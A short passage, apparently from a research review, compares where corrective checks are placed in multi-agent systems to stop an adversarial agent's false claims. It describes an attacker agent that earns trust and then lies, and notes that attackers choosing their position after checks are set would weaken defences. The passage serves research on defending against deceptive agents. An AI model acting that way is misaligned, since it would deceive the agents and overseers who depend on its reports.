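Of these six, only Sherlock compared different locations for a corrective check at equal cost. In the earlier tests of placement, careful placement helped Wang and colleagues' audits only a little, and it helped Itkin's correctors a lot only when the other agents had no evidence of their own. Placement therefore seems to matter most when the other agents can't check a claim themselves, as is often true of workers that see only their part of a task.

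In none of these experiments could the attacker choose its position after the checks were in place, although that choice makes a partial defence of the 13-agent tree much weaker. The attacker that earned trust before lying stayed in the same position, yet its change in behaviour was enough to make a working defence harmful.
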